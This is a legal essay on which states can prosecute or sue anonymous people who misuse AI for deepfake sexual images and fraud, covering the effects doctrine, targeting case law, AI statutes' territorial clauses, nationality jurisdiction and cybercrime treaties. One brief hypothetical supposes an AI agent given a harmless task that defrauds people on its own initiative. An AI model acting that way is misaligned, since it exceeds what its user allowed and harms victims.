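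However, the police know only where the harm fell, which is half of what the test requires. Intention and foreseeability depend on the operator's state of mind, which investigators have to infer from whatever the operator left behind. If the picture's caption gives the woman's name and the Sydney school where she teaches, there is little to dispute. If the picture shows only a face taken from a stock of scraped photographs, the operator may not have known that she was Australian.

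### Is an online act any different from a letter?

Lawyers were arguing about how the effects doctrine applies to the internet long before generative AI. In *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998) the American law professor Jack Goldsmith imagined a Seattle company that sells digital books. It sends *Lady Chatterley's Lover* to two customers whose email addresses do not reveal where they live. One is in Singapore, where the book is illegal in Goldsmith's example, and the other is in London, where the sale infringes copyright. Goldsmith thought that Singapore and England could both apply their law. People had been causing harm across borders by post and telephone for generations, and an online sale was "functionally identical". Lawyers had long abandoned the idea that every transaction must have one governing law, and newspapers were already liable for the harm they caused wherever they were sold.

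David Post, another American law professor, disputed nearly every step of this argument in *Against "Against Cyberanarchy"* (2002). He pointed out that the principles Goldsmith called settled had once been radical. A professor in 1900 could have argued, in almost the same words, that the telegraph changed nothing, so a state still had no power over acts outside its borders. Post also argued that whether two things are identical depends on the question. Life on land and life in the sea are subject to the same law of gravity but breathe in different ways.

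Post's main argument was about scale. He asked readers to picture a map with a light for every event that affects Singapore at a given moment. In 1450 nearly all the lights would have been in or near Singapore. In 1950 more would have been abroad, but the island would still have been recognizable by its brightness. On a map of online events, the lights would be scattered all over the world. A rule that once applied to a few unusual transactions would then apply to almost everything, and every website would have to obey every country's law. Post also objected that governments are supposed to rule by consent, and the bookseller in Seattle has never consented to Singapore's rule.

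Post is persuasive about the bookseller, who is doing something lawful at home and cannot tell where the customers are. An operator who sends a woman a fake sexual picture of herself is in a different position. Post contrasts occasional bullets crossing a border with constant shrapnel from every direction, and he quotes the Restatement's view that nobody objects to jurisdiction over the shooting. Sending the deepfake is like the shooting, and few people would think it mattered that someone who fired a rifle across a border had not consented to the law on the other side.

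AI strengthens the argument from scale in one respect. Post wrote that online offers were new because they were instant, almost free, and could reach millions of people. In 2002, a fraudster who wanted to deceive people individually still had to write to each of them in a language he knew. A language model can do that work for thousands of people in dozens of languages, so one wrongdoer can now harm people in many countries. Post worried that it was unfair for one person to have to answer to many countries' laws, but that unfairness looks different when the person has set out to rob people in those countries.

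### Aiming at a state

Courts looking for a position between Goldsmith's and Post's have usually turned to targeting, under which a state may act if the defendant aimed at it but not if the harm arrived there by chance. Not every court requires targeting. Solmone (2020), in *The Respect for Freedom of Expression and the Exercise of State Jurisdiction*, distinguishes it from "access-based" jurisdiction, which requires only that people in the country can open the page. The Court of Justice of the European Union took the access-based approach in *Hejduk* (2015), a dispute about photographs on a German website. It held that an Austrian court could hear the photographer's claim because people in Austria could see the pictures, even though the site was not directed at Austria. The Austrian court could rule only on the damage done in Austria. The Volokh Conspiracy, an American law blog, objected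 that such a rule would subject everyone to jurisdiction everywhere.

Chivvis's *Reexamining the Yahoo! Litigations* (2007) discusses an earlier example, in which a Paris court in 2000 ordered Yahoo to deal with Nazi memorabilia on its auction pages, under threat of a daily fine. The judge accepted that Yahoo had not meant to do wrong in France, but held that France had suffered the damage. Yahoo also removed the items from its American site, where they had probably been lawful. Chivvis wanted courts to require an intentional act, aimed at the country, that the defendant knew was likely to cause harm there. He limited the proposal to civil cases because he thought a state had a stronger claim over crimes such as fraud or the exploitation of children. Much AI misuse is criminal, so the proposal would not cover it.

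His three requirements come from *Calder v. Jones* (1984), in which an actress who lived and worked in California sued the *National Enquirer*, a Florida company, for libel. The U.S. Supreme Court let the California court hear the case because the defendants had directed their actions at the state where she would suffer most. *Calder* concerns adjudicative jurisdiction, but judges apply much the same test to the reach of a law, asking whether the person targeted the place.

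The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, first answered that question narrowly. In *AMA Multimedia v. Wanat* (2020), a company sued the Polish operator of a pornography site for infringing its rights. Nearly a fifth of the site's users were American, but the court found that the operator had not targeted the United States, because the market for pornography was global and he had sought viewers everywhere.

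Five years later the same court, with a larger panel, overruled *Wanat* in *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025). Briskin, a Californian, accused Shopify, a Canadian company that processes payments for online shops, of secretly taking shoppers' personal data. Shopify replied that it operated across the United States and was "agnostic" about where shoppers lived. The court thought it would be perverse if a company could escape the courts of every state by directing its business at all fifty. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Differential Targeting of the Forum in Jurisdictional Analysis* explains that, under the new rule, a platform aims at a state if its contacts there are its own choice and not "random, isolated, or fortuitous".

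Although Shopify was indifferent to shoppers' locations, it conceded that its software could identify where Briskin's device was, according to the law firm Duane Morris (2025). Reed Smith, also a law firm, reports that Shopify allegedly learned shoppers' locations before or shortly after it put its tracking software on their devices.

*Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, is critical of the decision and notes that the judges overruled two precedents besides *Wanat*. Public Citizen, the advocacy group whose lawyers represented Briskin, had argued that the earlier ruling would stop states from holding online wrongdoers to account. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and New Jersey, still takes the narrower view. In *Hasson v. FullStory* it held that the pizza chain Papa Johns had not aimed at Pennsylvania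 by running tracking code on its national website, because the market for pizza is national. A New Jersey court has since applied that reasoning to an alleged worldwide price-fixing conspiracy among perfume makers.

Under the narrow view, a fraudster who uses AI to attack people everywhere has not aimed at any particular state, so, oddly, fewer courts have jurisdiction than if the fraudster had attacked only people in Ohio. *Briskin* avoids this result, at least where the operator knows or can easily find out where the victims are.

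A harder case is an operator who picks a particular woman but neither knows nor cares that she lives in Australia. He has plainly aimed at her, but it is less clear that he has aimed at Australia. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court required the defendant's own conduct to create the connection with the place, so an American judge might find the link too weak if her living there is the only connection. The German result rule would avoid this difficulty because it does not require aim.

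### When the software picks the victim

Now suppose the operator doesn't choose the victim. He tells an AI agent, a program that can carry out a series of steps by itself, to find people likely to pay and persuade them to send money. The agent searches public profiles, picks a retired man in Osaka, writes to him in Japanese, pretends to be his bank and asks for yen. The operator is asleep, and may never learn that Japan was involved.

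In the Alcoa case, Hand considered the loosely related question of whether it mattered that the foreign defendants in earlier cases had sent people to the United States to carry out part of their plan. He thought it did not, because a human agent is "merely an animate means of executing his principal's purposes" and no different, for this purpose, from an inanimate one. On that reasoning, what the software did in Osaka counts as the operator's act. Hand was discussing who had performed the agreement, though. He still required an intention to affect the country concerned, and the operator intended to take money from someone, wherever they were.

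*Briskin* suggests a way to close this gap. Nobody at Shopify looked up Briskin's location, but the company's software detected it, and the judges held Shopify to what it could learn from that software. An agent that writes in Japanese and asks for yen has adapted its work to Japan more thoroughly than the Polish website adapted to the United States, and its operator chose to allow this. It seems right to treat someone who sends out a program to rob people anywhere as having aimed at each place where it robs someone. Otherwise he could avoid jurisdiction by not reading the logs. No court in these cases had to decide the point, and a defendant would answer that Shopify, unlike him, designed its system to track people's locations.

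The argument is weaker if the person gave the agent a harmless task and the agent did something harmful on its own initiative. The person then intended no harm, in Japan or elsewhere, so Hand's first condition fails. A foreseeability test might still be satisfied if the person knew that the agent was prone to acting this way.

### The territorial clauses of AI statutes

Legislators have written effects clauses into AI law. Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) covers, among others, providers and deployers outside the Union "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses one under its own authority. A company in Toronto that screens job applications with AI for a client in Lyon can therefore come under the Act even if it has no office or server in Europe.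 An introductory recital narrows this a little by referring to output "intended to be used in the Union".

This may also cover the operator of a deepfake scheme, since the pictures are output and people in Europe may see them. But the same article exempts individuals from obligations when they use AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity, and the definition of a deployer also excludes such use. In the Act's terms, someone who makes fake pictures of a former girlfriend out of spite is pursuing a personal activity. A professional scammer has a weaker claim to the exclusion, but the most relevant duty would be to disclose that the video is a deepfake, and a fraudster is unlikely to comply.

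South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has a broader clause. Article 4 extends the Act to acts abroad that affect the domestic market or users in the country, and does not mention intention or a substantial effect. However, the Act's main duties fall on "AI business operators", meaning those, including individuals, who develop AI or offer products and services that use it as a business. A person who only uses somebody else's image generator is a user, whom the clause is meant to protect, and does not bear those duties.

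These clauses are therefore much more likely to cover the companies behind the models than an anonymous person who misuses them. The company in Case A may have duties in Europe and Korea if it serves customers there, but the person who stole the credentials almost certainly has none under either Act. A group that resold access to AI services, as Microsoft alleges its defendants did, comes closer to having such duties because it was offering a service for money. Against anyone else who misuses a model, a state that has suffered harm must rely on its ordinary law on fraud, threats, harassment and sexual images. Data-protection law has similar territorial clauses and a longer record of enforcement.

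### Sydney, and then forty countries

In Case A the effects doctrine gives two states a claim. Australia can rely on the harm to the woman in Sydney, and the United States on the harm to the company whose service the operator abused and perhaps to the customer whose credentials the operator stole. Case B involves no American company or stolen account, so the United States has no effects claim. Australia's claim is as strong as before, because the harm to the woman is the same whether the picture was made in a data centre in Virginia or on a laptop.

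In Case A the company may still have the prompts, and a prompt that mentions the woman's name and her suburb would show that the operator knew where the harm would be felt. In Case B investigators have only the picture, the caption and the website. If Australia's law requires that the operator meant or expected to harm someone there, proving it in Case B may depend on how much the operator wrote in the caption.

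Suppose an operator uses AI to make a fake video in which the head of a well-known bank recommends an investment, and people in forty countries send money. In Germany one victim may be enough, because the loss is an element of fraud and section 9 sets no minimum. Under a test like the one in *Intel*, each state would have to show a substantial effect at home, and a country with three victims might fail. The European judges considered the combined effect on Europe of different parts of Intel's conduct, but they did not add up harm across the world, so that country could not count the thousands of victims elsewhere. In the United States, *Hasson* suggests that a video for the whole world is not aimed at any particular place, while *Briskin* suggests the opposite, especially if the operator was collecting payments and could see where they came from.

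Perhaps thirty or more states would then have a good claim, with no rule for choosing between them. While the operator is unknown, each state has only a small part of the loss and good reason to hope that another will do the expensive work of finding him. Once he is found, several may want to try him for the same video. Intel raised a similar worry when it warned that other competition authorities might punish the same conduct again.

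The forty laws are mostly alike on fraud, at least, so the operator cannot complain that one country forbade what another allowed.

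## The case for jurisdiction by nationality

Suppose one of the people in Germany who sent money after watching the fake bank video is a Turkish citizen, and the person who made it turns out to be a Frenchman living in Thailand. Nothing happened in France or Turkey, so neither has a territorial claim, but both may still have jurisdiction. France can rely on active nationality, which covers what a state's citizens do abroad. Turkey can rely on passive personality, which covers what other people do to a state's citizens abroad.

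Active nationality is older than passive personality and much less controversial. *Jurisdictional Creep* (Scher-Zagier, 2025) lists it among the three grounds that international law historically recognised, along with territory and universal crimes such as piracy. The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, rejected passive personality in 1965. It has since accepted that ground, while noting that it has historically been more controversial than the other two.

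### A state and its own citizens

David Post objected that the bookseller in Seattle had never consented to Singapore's laws. That objection is weaker when citizens make it against their own country. They can usually vote there and ask its consulates for help abroad, so it seems fair for them to obey some of its laws while they are away. They are also more likely than foreigners to know those laws. Other governments seldom mind, because a state that punishes its own citizen claims no authority over theirs and may spare them an expensive trial.

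Jurisdiction by nationality is most common in civil-law countries, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report on the Budapest Convention. French law covers any felony that a French citizen commits abroad, and lesser offences if they are also crimes where the person committed them. It also covers people who became French after the act.

British criminal law is mostly territorial, but Parliament has made exceptions for particular crimes. Section 72 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 lets English courts try British nationals for certain sexual offences abroad. Prosecutors used it against Richard Huckle, who received 22 life sentences for abusing children in Malaysia. The listed offences include making indecent "pseudo-photographs" of children, a term that covers realistic computer-made images. A British national who generates such images with AI in Bangkok can therefore stand trial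 in England.

The Computer Misuse Act 1990, the main British hacking statute, requires a "significant link" between the offence and the part of the United Kingdom where the trial takes place. Originally, either the hacker or the target computer had to be there. The Serious Crime Act 2015 added the hacker's British nationality as another link, if the act was also an offence in the country where it occurred. Before 2015, a British man in Spain who used stolen credentials to get into an image model in Virginia would have had no significant link with the United Kingdom. His nationality would now be enough, since Spain also punishes unauthorised access. If he instead ran a downloaded model on his own laptop, the Act would not apply, whatever his location, because he would not have broken into a computer.

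Dual criminality, the condition that the act must also be a crime where it happened, protects the citizen more than the other state. Without it, a government could punish its emigrants for criticism that is lawful where they live. Scher-Zagier fears that China will use international cooperation this way. During negotiations on the UN cybercrime treaty, China proposed special consideration for legal assistance requests when the conduct affects only the requesting state's own nationals.

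### The two Articles 22

The two main cybercrime treaties both deal with jurisdiction in their Article 22. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* is the formal name of the Budapest Convention, which had 78 parties by February 2025. The UN General Assembly adopted the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and the Council of the EU has published its text. The two articles compare as follows:

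| Ground or situation | Budapest Convention | UN Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Offence on the state's territory | Required | Required |
| Offence on its ships or aircraft | Required, but a state may opt out | Required |
| Offence by its national | Required if the act is a crime where it happened, or if no state has territorial jurisdiction there; a state may opt out | Optional; also covers stateless people who live there |
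| Offence against its national | No provision | Optional |
| Offence against the state itself | No provision | Optional |
| Certain acts abroad that prepare money laundering on its territory | No provision | Optional |
| Suspect is present, and the state refuses extradition because of nationality | Required | Required |
| Suspect is present, and the state refuses extradition for another reason | No provision | Optional |
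| Several states claim the case | Consult, where appropriate, on the best place to prosecute | Consult, as appropriate, to coordinate |

"Required" means that a state must give itself the power to prosecute, though it need not use that power in every case. Both treaties also let a state claim more jurisdiction than the table shows if its domestic law provides for it. A party to the Budapest Convention could therefore already claim jurisdiction over crimes against its citizens, although the treaty does not mention that ground.

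The duty to consult is weak. Under the Council of Europe's explanatory report, a state may delay or decline consultation if it thinks consulting would harm its investigation. The UN text also requires states to consider transferring proceedings to one another so that one state can handle the whole prosecution. That could help with the forty-country fraud, but no state has to transfer its case.

These rules apply only to the offences that each treaty requires states to create. The Budapest list includes hacking, computer fraud and child abuse material, but not sexual images of adults. The UN Convention adds the sharing of intimate images without consent, but it defines an intimate image as a visual recording that was private when someone made it, which describes a leaked photograph better than a fake one. The pictures of the woman in Sydney may therefore fall outside both treaties, although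 the use of stolen credentials in Case A falls within them.

The UN Convention is not yet in force. In early December 2026 it had 96 signatures but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs, according to Propp (2026), *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. Australia and the United Kingdom have signed, but the United States has not. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists Germany, Canada, the Netherlands and India as signing between June and September 2026. States can sign until 31 December, according to the United Nations. Russia proposed the treaty, and Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism,' 'subversion'* reported that the Russian parliament would receive the text, with reservations, by the end of the year.

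The three states that have ratified the treaty appear to be Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Qatar has declared that the articles on child abuse material, the grooming of children and intimate images do not bind it, because they contradict Sharia, its legislation and its social values. Qatar may well punish such acts under its own law, but the treaty does not require it to.

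### Citizens whom a state will not hand over

Many states refuse to extradite their own citizens. Brazil's constitution forbids extraditing anyone born Brazilian, and Germany's allows Germans to be extradited only to other members of the European Union and to international courts. Supporters argue that a state owes its citizens protection, and that a trial abroad puts a person before strangers, often in a foreign language and far from family. Distrust of foreign courts also plays a part. Countries with an English legal tradition have usually been more willing to extradite their own citizens, partly because their courts often could not try them for crimes committed abroad. Britain's willingness to do so is why Gary McKinnon had to fight extradition to the United States.

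If a state refuses extradition and cannot prosecute either, its citizens can commit a crime abroad, fly home and never face a court. Article 22 of the Budapest Convention therefore requires a state to have jurisdiction over its own national if it refuses extradition solely because of nationality, and the state cannot opt out. Article 24 then requires the state to consider prosecuting, a duty that Arnell and Faturoti want to tighten. The state must treat the case like a comparable domestic offence and report the outcome. Because the duty depends on a refused request, Australia would have to request the extradition of a suspect knowing that Brazil would refuse, and then ask Brazil to prosecute him.

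The UN Convention imposes a similar duty. The state must act without undue delay, and the states concerned must cooperate on evidence, but the treaty does not require a report on the outcome. It also recognises a compromise in which a state surrenders its citizen for trial on condition that he returns to serve the sentence. If another state has already sentenced him, his own state must consider enforcing that sentence where its law allows.

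These alternatives are useful because a trial at home takes place far from the victim and much of the evidence. Prosecutors in Brazil would need a witness from Sydney and perhaps logs from Virginia. They could also drop the case if they would drop a similar domestic one. Still, the UN Convention could create a duty where none exists now. Russia does not extradite its citizens, and because it is not a party to the Budapest Convention, it has no duty under that treaty to consider prosecuting them instead. It would acquire one if it ratified the UN Convention without excluding the article that creates the duty.

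### Protecting citizens abroad

Passive personality is most useful to people who live outside their own country. Suppose the woman in the pictures is an Australian working in a country where the police take no interest in deepfakes. She suffers the harm there, and nobody knows where the operator is. Australia may be the only state willing to investigate, and its only link to the case is her nationality. If it cannot claim jurisdiction on that basis, no willing state can investigate.

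States that accept jurisdiction based on the victim's nationality usually limit it to the worst crimes. Scher-Zagier notes that the Restatement (Fourth) gives more than a dozen American examples, all involving violence or terrorism. Terrorists sometimes choose victims for their nationality, which makes the link between the crime and the victim's state less accidental. German law is broader, covering offences against Germans abroad if the act is a crime where it happened. Since 1975, French law has covered almost any crime against a French citizen anywhere, although France had opposed Turkey's similar law in the *Lotus* case half a century earlier. In 1989 the French justice minister told the legislature that the French rule was "manifest imperialism".

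The clause in the UN Convention covers any of the treaty's offences, including fraud and hacking. Its wording comes from the UN treaties on organised crime (2000) and corruption (2003). Scher-Zagier argues that the negotiators copied it with little thought while they fought over which acts to criminalise. On this argument, the clause is riskier in the Convention because most individual crimes fall outside the organised-crime treaty, and the corruption treaty mostly concerns public officials. An earlier draft also counted companies as victims, but negotiators narrowed the final clause to cover only people.

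The classic warning about passive personality is the case of A. K. Cutting, an American newspaper editor living in Mexico in 1886. Cutting fell out with Emigdio Medina, a Mexican who planned a rival paper, and called him a coward in the *El Paso Herald*, a Texas newspaper. When Cutting returned to Mexico, the authorities arrested him under a law covering crimes against Mexicans anywhere, and a court sentenced him to a year's hard labour. Secretary of State Thomas Bayard protested that any American editor who visited Mexico could be treated the same way. The State Department argued that such laws subjected people "not merely to a dual, but an indefinite responsibility".

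Scher-Zagier gives a modern example. An American journalist finds that an American company has left Russian citizens' data exposed online, and reports it. Russia could call this illegal access to a computer and ask Turkey to arrest and extradite her when she passes through Istanbul. The UN Convention's dual criminality rule might not protect her, because it requires that the offence be punishable in the requesting and requested states, here Russia and Turkey, whether or not she broke the law in the United States, where she acted. Turkey could refuse if it had substantial grounds to believe that Russia wanted to punish her for her political opinions, but the treaty does not require it to.

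The law professor Geoffrey Watson has defended passive personality, arguing that with a dual-criminality condition it intrudes on other states no more than the accepted grounds do. Watson thinks a state that does not plan to prosecute someone has no good reason to object when another state does. Scher-Zagier answers that a state may deliberately choose not to prosecute, for example to avoid deterring lawful speech, and that this choice is part of its sovereignty.

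That answer is strong when everybody knows who the journalist is and where she works. It is weaker against an anonymous operator, because the state where he acted has not decided to leave him alone and may not know he exists. An investigation by the victim's state would therefore override nobody's decision, though a later prosecution might. Watson's condition has a similar timing problem. Police cannot check whether the act was a crime where it happened until they know where that was, so they would have to investigate first and apply the condition before a trial.

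Scher-Zagier would prefer to drop passive personality, or at least limit it to violent crimes that all states condemn, and rely instead on the effects doctrine and the state's right to protect its vital interests. In Scher-Zagier's example, a man in Germany guesses the password to the phone of an American woman living there. Passive personality would give the United States jurisdiction, although it has little reason to get involved. The argument is persuasive as long as Germany enforces its own law. But the proposal would do nothing for the Australian whose local police will not help, because a deepfake is neither violent nor a threat to Australia's vital interests, and its effects are mostly outside Australia.

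### What a passport adds in Cases A and B

Active nationality cannot justify opening an investigation in either case, because nobody knows the operator's nationality. The provider's records in Case A would not establish it, since even a genuine name, payment card and network address do not prove citizenship. When Microsoft traced members of the group it sued, it reported where they seemed to live, which might not be where they were citizens.

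Nationality becomes more useful once someone has identified the operator. Suppose he is a Brazilian who made the pictures in a rented flat in Lisbon and has since gone home. Portugal has a claim because he acted there, and Australia has one because of the harm in Sydney, but Brazil has him and will not extradite him. As a party to the Budapest Convention, Brazil must be able to try him for the computer intrusion in Case A. If Portugal or Australia requests his extradition and then his prosecution, Brazil must put the intrusion case to its prosecutors. Whether Brazil can try him for the pictures depends on its own law.

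In Case B there was no intrusion, so that treaty creates no duty, and Brazil's jurisdiction depends on how far its law covers its citizens' acts abroad. A Brazilian prosecutor would have an advantage, however, if the operator took his laptop home, because the best evidence would then be in Brazil with him.

States can use passive personality from the first day in both cases, since the woman can prove her nationality as easily as her address. It adds little if she is Australian, because Australia already has a claim based on the harm, but it could also give New Zealand a claim if she is a New Zealander living in Sydney. The UN clause does not cover companies, so the American company in Case A could not rely on it, but the United States has other grounds for jurisdiction.

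People in forty countries lost money to the fake bank video. Some of them were living abroad or held two passports, so far more than forty states could have a claim based on a victim's nationality, and the operator has no practical way to know which ones. Shopify's software could detect where a shopper's device was, but not which passport the shopper held. A court that required the operator to have targeted a particular state would therefore rarely find that he had targeted a victim's country of citizenship.

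The satirical deepfake of a foreign minister raises a worse problem than the fraud. Under passive personality, the minister's citizenship could be enough for jurisdiction even if nobody in the minister's country had seen the video, whereas the effects doctrine would at least require that country to show that the video had some consequence there.

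## Can a court hear a case against someone nobody can name or locate?

Even if the minister's country may apply its law to the video, a court there needs adjudicative jurisdiction over the person who made it before it can decide a case against him. Such jurisdiction normally depends on facts about him, such as where he lives or which countries he has dealt with. If he is anonymous, the court may have to decide whether it has jurisdiction without knowing those facts.

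The difficulty arises mostly in civil cases. Police can investigate an unknown person, but criminal courts generally don't hear a case until there is a suspect, and an American federal criminal trial cannot begin unless the defendant is present. A civil plaintiff, however, can file a claim without naming the defendant.

### Suing John Doe

After suing a "John Doe", as Microsoft did, an American plaintiff asks the court for permission to subpoena intermediaries, such as a web host or a cryptocurrency exchange, that may hold the defendant's name, address or payment details. The plaintiff needs permission because the two sides must normally hold a planning conference before either can demand evidence, and they cannot hold one while the defendant is unidentified.

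Judges give permission for "good cause". The federal court for northern California looks for four things:

- a defendant described well enough to show that he is a real person whom a federal court could hear a case against;
- an account of the plaintiff's efforts to find him;
- a claim that could survive a motion to dismiss;
- a reasonable prospect that the subpoenas will reveal enough to deliver the court papers.

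Early in 2025 two judges of that court, ruling seven weeks apart, applied the first requirement quite differently.

In *Nibi, Inc. v. John Doe* (Northern District of California, 2025), impostors joined a software company's email conversation with a bank, using an address one letter different from the bank's, and tricked the company into sending them about $4 million in digital assets. The company traced some of the network addresses and cryptocurrency wallets they had used. Judge Eumi Lee accepted these as evidence that the impostors were real people who could be sued in federal court, and allowed the company's subpoenas. She did not discuss whether a court in California would have jurisdiction over them.

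In *Jambulingham v. Defendant 1*, a 2025 case in the Northern District of California, a man had lost about $182,000 to two fake cryptocurrency exchanges. His experts traced the money to wallets at two real exchanges, KuCoin and OKX, and he asked the court to let him find out who owned the wallets. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín refused. She read the first requirement as including a likelihood that the court would have jurisdiction over the defendants, who probably lived abroad. The plaintiff argued that they did business throughout the United States through a website, and that he had opened the website and lost his money in the court's district, but she wanted "concrete information." She left him free to try again, though he would need facts about the defendants before he could get discovery about them. She relied partly on *Wanat*, so since *Briskin* a similar plaintiff might do better if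 he could show that the fraudsters knew where he was.

Federal courts in Washington, D.C., require less. The plaintiff needs "a good faith belief" that the subpoenas will help to establish jurisdiction, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in *Malibu Media, LLC v. Doe* (2015). The standard comes from a copyright case, *AF Holdings, LLC v. Does 1-1058*, summarised by the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center. AF Holdings sued 1,058 unnamed internet users and subpoenaed their internet providers, intending to negotiate a settlement with each subscriber. The appeals court held in 2014 that this was an abuse of discovery, because the company could not honestly have expected to successfully sue most of those people in Washington. Network addresses give a rough location, so AF Holdings could have sorted the users by region first. A Californian judge accepted that kind of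 check in a different AF Holdings suit, but it would not help against an operator who connects through a relay in another country.

Some plaintiffs choose a court with power over an intermediary. Rosario and Palley's *When the defendant's identity is unknown* describes a trading platform, ZG TOP, that tracked stolen funds to a wallet at the exchange Bittrex and sued the unknown thief in Seattle, where Bittrex was located. The court allowed early discovery in 2019, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Expedited discovery may enable obtaining relief from unidentified cryptocurrency hackers*. A court there can certainly give orders to the exchange, but whether it has power over the thief depends on how much weight the thief's choice of exchange deserves.

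If the subpoenas reveal five names, the plaintiff must then show jurisdiction over each person separately. A court has general jurisdiction over anyone who lives in its state, and can hear any claim against them. It has only specific jurisdiction over an outsider, limited to claims connected with something the person deliberately did in the state or aimed at it. The U.S. Supreme Court has not explained how specific jurisdiction applies to online conduct, as Bjeldanes notes in *Cleaning Up Digital Pollution* (2026).

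### Rule 4(k)(2), step by step

Before 1993 a federal court could usually reach a foreign defendant only if a particular federal statute, or the law of the state where the court sat, allowed it. A foreigner might have extensive dealings with the United States as a whole but too few with any one state to be sued there. In 1987 the Supreme Court declined to fill this gap and suggested that the drafters of the federal rules do so. They filled it in 1993 with Rule 4(k)(2), which Microsoft relies on as a fallback in its Virginia complaint.

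The D.C. Circuit's *Mwani v. Bin Laden* (2005) goes through the rule for defendants whom nobody could find. In 1998 a truck bomb outside the American embassy in Nairobi killed more than 200 people, 12 of them American. Kenyan victims and relatives sued Osama bin Laden and al Qaeda in Washington. The appeals court identified four conditions:

1. The claim arises under federal law.
2. The plaintiff has served a summons.
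3. No single state's courts have jurisdiction over the defendant.
4. Hearing the case is consistent with the Constitution and federal law.

The first condition was easy to meet, because the victims sued under a federal statute that lets foreigners claim for violations of international law. The same condition will exclude some victims of AI misuse. A company whose service the operator broke into can sue under the federal hacking statute, but someone who sues only for defamation or invasion of privacy usually relies on state law. A judge had let the plaintiffs meet the second condition by publishing notices for six weeks in three newspapers, including an Arabic paper that had carried a fatwa by bin Laden.

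Read literally, the third condition would require a court to check all fifty states. The D.C. Circuit adopted a simpler test from the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. A defendant who wants to avoid Rule 4(k)(2) has to name a state where the plaintiff could sue him, which amounts to accepting jurisdiction there. If he names none, the court can use the rule. Bin Laden and al Qaeda had not accepted the jurisdiction of any state, so the D.C. Circuit treated the condition as met.

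The shortcut applies almost too easily to an anonymous operator, who meets its condition by staying silent. He might live in Illinois, like one of the people Microsoft traced, in which case Illinois courts could hear the case and the rule should not apply. But he can correct the mistake only by appearing and revealing where the plaintiff could sue him, which is much of what the subpoenas were meant to discover. Some other American courts require the plaintiff to certify first, from readily available information, that no state would have jurisdiction. If the operator is hiding behind a relay, an honest plaintiff could certify only that he knows of no state that would.

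The fourth condition required enough contacts between the defendants and the country as a whole. The D.C. Circuit held that bin Laden's attack met it because he had aimed the attack at the United States, even though the plaintiffs were Kenyan. This is the targeting test from the effects cases, applied to the whole country instead of a single U.S. state.

### What *Fuld* changed

For years, several appeals courts gave foreign defendants in federal court the same constitutional protection as defendants in state courts. The plaintiff had to show "minimum contacts", meaning a deliberate connection, related to the claim, between the defendant and the place. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this practice in June 2025 in *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization*. American victims of attacks in Israel and the West Bank had sued the Palestine Liberation Organization and the Palestinian Authority. A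 2019 statute treated both bodies as consenting to such suits if they paid certain attackers or their families, or carried on certain activities in the United States.

The Supreme Court upheld the statute. The Fourteenth Amendment limits the jurisdiction of state courts, partly to stop states from intruding on one another. The Fifth Amendment, which limits federal courts, allows a more flexible approach because only the federal government has authority over the whole country and beyond it.

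The Court did not decide what limit, if any, replaces minimum contacts. The victims' families argued that the Fifth Amendment sets no territorial limit. The government asked the justices not to go that far, partly because other countries might respond by forcing Americans to defend cases in foreign courts. The justices stressed that the statute covered one kind of claim against two named organisations that had dealt with the United States for decades. They also left open whether jurisdiction must at least be reasonable, which depends on the burden on the defendant, the country's interest in the case and the plaintiff's interest in a remedy.

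Two appeals courts had to apply the ruling to Rule 4(k)(2) in the summer of 2026. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Rodriguez v. Imperial Brands, PLC* (2026), the heirs of a Cuban cigarette manufacturer sued two British companies for profiting from its confiscated factory. The court held that the rule no longer carries a formal requirement of minimum contacts, but refused jurisdiction as unreasonable. It found that the burden on one of the companies would be "severe", partly because British law forbids British companies to defend such suits without permission. In the D.C. Circuit's *Gligorov v. Nation of Brunei* (2026), a Slovenian consultant accused three foreign companies of helping to ruin him. The main American link was a meeting at a hotel in Beverly Hills. Because both sides accepted a reasonableness test, the court assumed without deciding that it applied, and found that the consultant had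 not met it.

Transnational Litigation Blog's *Eleventh Circuit Applies Fuld in Helms-Burton Case* (2026) objects that this reading turns a rule meant to fill a small gap into a "superhighway" for suits against foreigners. The post would keep the minimum contacts requirement unless Congress has specifically provided otherwise. The blog's *D.C. Circuit on Personal Jurisdiction in Foreign-Cubed Cases* points out that the presumption against extraterritoriality, the rule at issue in *Abitron*, already blocks some of these suits, since a claim about purely foreign conduct will often fail under the statute anyway.

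The change helps plaintiffs less than it first appears when the operator is anonymous. Minimum contacts depend on what the defendant did, and some of that is visible, such as a stolen American account, a ransom note in English or a caption naming a school in Ohio. But reasonableness depends partly on who he is. A court cannot weigh the burden of a trial in Virginia on someone who may live in Maryland or in Hanoi, or know whether his country forbids him to take part. If he does not appear, nobody argues that the burden is too great, and the court will probably decide on the other two factors. In Case A that should be enough for the American company, which would very likely have passed the old test too. *Fuld* matters more to an American victim of a fraud that the operator aimed at no particular country. It does not help a victim who relies on state law. *D.C. Circuit Holds Fuld Does Not Apply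 to District of Columbia*, on the Transnational Litigation Blog, reports that the court still required minimum contacts in a defamation case under local law.

### Persons unknown in England

English claimants can sue "persons unknown" by describing what they did, for example as the people who took certain cryptocurrency on a certain day. A description alone is not enough. In *Cameron v Liverpool Victoria Insurance* (2019), the UK Supreme Court refused to let a woman sue an unidentified hit-and-run driver because nobody could notify him of the claim. An online fraudster can be easier to sue because he often leaves an email address or a wallet through which someone can send him the papers.

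Since the fraudster may be abroad, the claimant also asks for permission to serve the claim outside England. She has to show that there is a serious issue to be tried, that she has a good arguable case that one of a list of grounds applies, and that England is clearly the right place for the trial. The list covers civil wrongs that cause damage in England and claims about property there. Neither ground depends on where the defendant is or whether he was aiming at England, so in practice the English approach is close to an effects test without the American requirement of targeting.

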